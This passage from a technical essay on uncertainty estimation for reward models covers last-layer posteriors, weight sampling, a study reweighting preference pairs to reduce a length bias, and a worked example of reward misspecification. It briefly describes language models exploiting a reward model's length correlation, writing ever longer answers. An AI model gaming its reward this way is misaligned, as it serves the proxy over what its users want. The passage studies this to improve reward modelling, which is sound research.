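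In the same experiments, a Laplace approximation over the whole network had good log likelihood but poor calibration. It ignored all correlations between weights, so the result does not apply to a last-layer posterior with a full covariance matrix. But it does show that the harm from a cruder approximation can outweigh the benefit of covering more weights. The prior's shape may also matter more for a head than these results suggest, because a head's posterior can be computed almost exactly.

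Temperature has a simpler effect on a Gaussian head, where it multiplies every standard deviation by √T and leaves the mean rewards unchanged. A developer therefore has to tune T by log loss or calibration rather than ranking accuracy, as with a probe's λ.

#### Sampling larger networks

Sampling no longer needs hundreds of processors. Sommer and Rügamer argue that it now takes about as long as the initial training, and collect recent results in support:

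| Network | Sampled weights | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Log predictive density (higher is better) | −0.30, ensemble | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Log predictive density | −0.99, ensemble | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | Calibration error | 0.014, averaged weights | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights in total | 218 million | AUC for detecting unfamiliar inputs | 0.80, ordinary training | 0.95 |

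These examples were chosen to support a position, and the language model's loss on English text rose slightly, from 4.20 to 4.40. But they still show that sampling is feasible for part of a language model, and so probably for part of a reward model.

Convergence is harder to establish. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a chain's measurements can look stable even when it would need exponentially long to reach the rest of the posterior. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), four training runs ended in four different modes, and the researchers started one chain from each. On the larger of two test networks, one family of samplers stayed close to its starting points. Another gave matching results from all four starting points but produced only 70 to 170 effective draws from ten million gradient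 evaluations per chain.

### Sampling around one reward model

For some purposes, sampling weights near one trained network is enough. *From Global to Local* (2025) argues for this narrower aim, and its benchmark shows that common samplers can recover useful information about the region around a solution without any guarantee about the whole posterior.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the idea to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 74,508 preference pairs. The model favoured long and heavily formatted answers. Their method has four steps:

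1. Draw sets of weights near the trained ones by taking noisy gradient steps. A Gaussian centred on the trained weights keeps the draws from wandering off.
2. For each draw, compute the loss on every training pair and on groups of benchmark pairs. In the Easy group the better answer is longer or more formatted, in the Hard group the worse answer is, and in the Normal group the two match in style.
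3. Compute the covariance between each training pair's loss and each group's loss. If a training pair's loss and the Hard loss tend to fall together, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.
4. Choose weights for the training pairs that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, then retrain the model.

They tried one version with these three groups and another that split each group by subject, giving fifteen groups. The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs.

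| Test | Original | Three groups | Fifteen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The three-group version lowered Easy accuracy by 44 percentage points on safety prompts that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs because they teach the model to favor longer answers, but they also teach it not to refuse needlessly. Resetting their weights to 1 cut the drop to 13 points and kept the gain on Hard pairs.

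The covariances show which training pairs sustain a bias, but the spread of the draws is not a credible interval. The sampler ran at a temperature of about 250, so 74,508 pairs counted for as much as 300, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy is not well understood theoretically. They measured the improvement on the same benchmark that supplied the groups used to define it. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although they consulted it when choosing settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell in both versions.

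Sampling took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. The resulting weights also raised Hard accuracy on other sizes of the same model, by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points on a Llama model. A last-layer Gaussian could supply similar covariances in seconds once the activations are stored, since the covariance of two losses is approximately gᵀH⁻¹h, where g and h are their gradients with respect to the head. It would ignore how retraining changes the features. Comparing the two methods would show how much of the benefit depends on sampling the deeper layers.

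### When optimisation leaves the training data

If a model cannot represent the truth exactly, more labels make its posterior concentrate on the parameters that bring it closest to the truth on average over the training inputs. This does not limit its error on other inputs.

Let t be the length of an answer, measured so that the longest training answer has t = 1. Suppose the true reward is 2t − t², which rises until t = 1 and then falls. Training lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ratings have noise with standard deviation 1. The best straight line is t + 1/6, which is never wrong by more than 1/6 on the training range. With 10,000 ratings and a flat prior, the typical fit gives these 95% intervals:

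| Length | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.17 ± 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.17 ± 0.17 | −3.00 |

The interval is almost nine times as wide at t = 3 as at t = 0.5, which correctly reflects that the long answer is unfamiliar. But the error at t = 3 is still 71 posterior standard deviations. A language model trained to raise this reward would write longer and longer answers.

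Subtracting k standard deviations from the predicted reward can stop this growth, but only if k is larger than √(n/12). With 100 ratings, the threshold is 2.9. At k = 3, the highest-scoring answer has length 1.52 and a true reward of 0.73, compared with the best possible value of 1. With 10,000 ratings, the threshold is 29, so the same penalty no longer stops the growth. The penalty becomes less effective because the extra ratings of ordinary answers narrow the interval without correcting the line.

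Real preference data can start the same process. Wang and colleagues cite findings that the longer answer is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. Language models trained against those rewards readily exploit the correlation.

### How good is the case for stopping at the last layer?

The strongest practical argument for a last-layer posterior is that it takes little compute and is mathematically sound for what it covers. Unlike the full network, the model with frozen features has a single mode and lets a developer compare a Gaussian approximation with exact sampling.

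Ranking inputs by novelty is another good use. In the length example, the wide interval at t = 3 is a good reason to ask for a rating there, and a single rating would probably reveal the problem, because it would fall about six noise standard deviations below the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one set of images could detect images from another, and some of their results also favour simple methods that work on activations. One such method, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data, relative to the spread of the training activations.

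| Source of unfamiliar images | Sampled network posterior | Ensemble | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.991 |

The figures are AUCs. The last-layer variance zᵀH⁻¹z is a similar squared distance, so it may rank inputs by novelty well even though it omits most of the network's uncertainty. It still can't distinguish a flawed proof from a correct one that has the same activation.

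Last-layer methods also work better when the features suit the task, as *RewardUQ* found for networks already trained on preferences. A developer with graded labels can check how well the features suit a new task by fitting the head on increasing numbers of labels. With noise variance 1 and no prior, fitting a head with p weights to n labels adds roughly p/(n − p) to the squared error on new inputs. For 4,096 weights, that is 0.69 with 10,000 labels and 0.07 with 60,000. Repeated ratings of the same answers give the noise variance. Any error that remains after subtracting the noise variance and the error from fitting the head is feature error or misspecification, which the last-layer posterior does not include.

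This check covers only inputs like the training data. In the proof example, the remaining squared error would be 0.36, which is easy to detect. In the length example, it would be 0.006, too small for this check to detect, even though the model is off by more than 6 on an answer three times as long as any it was trained on.
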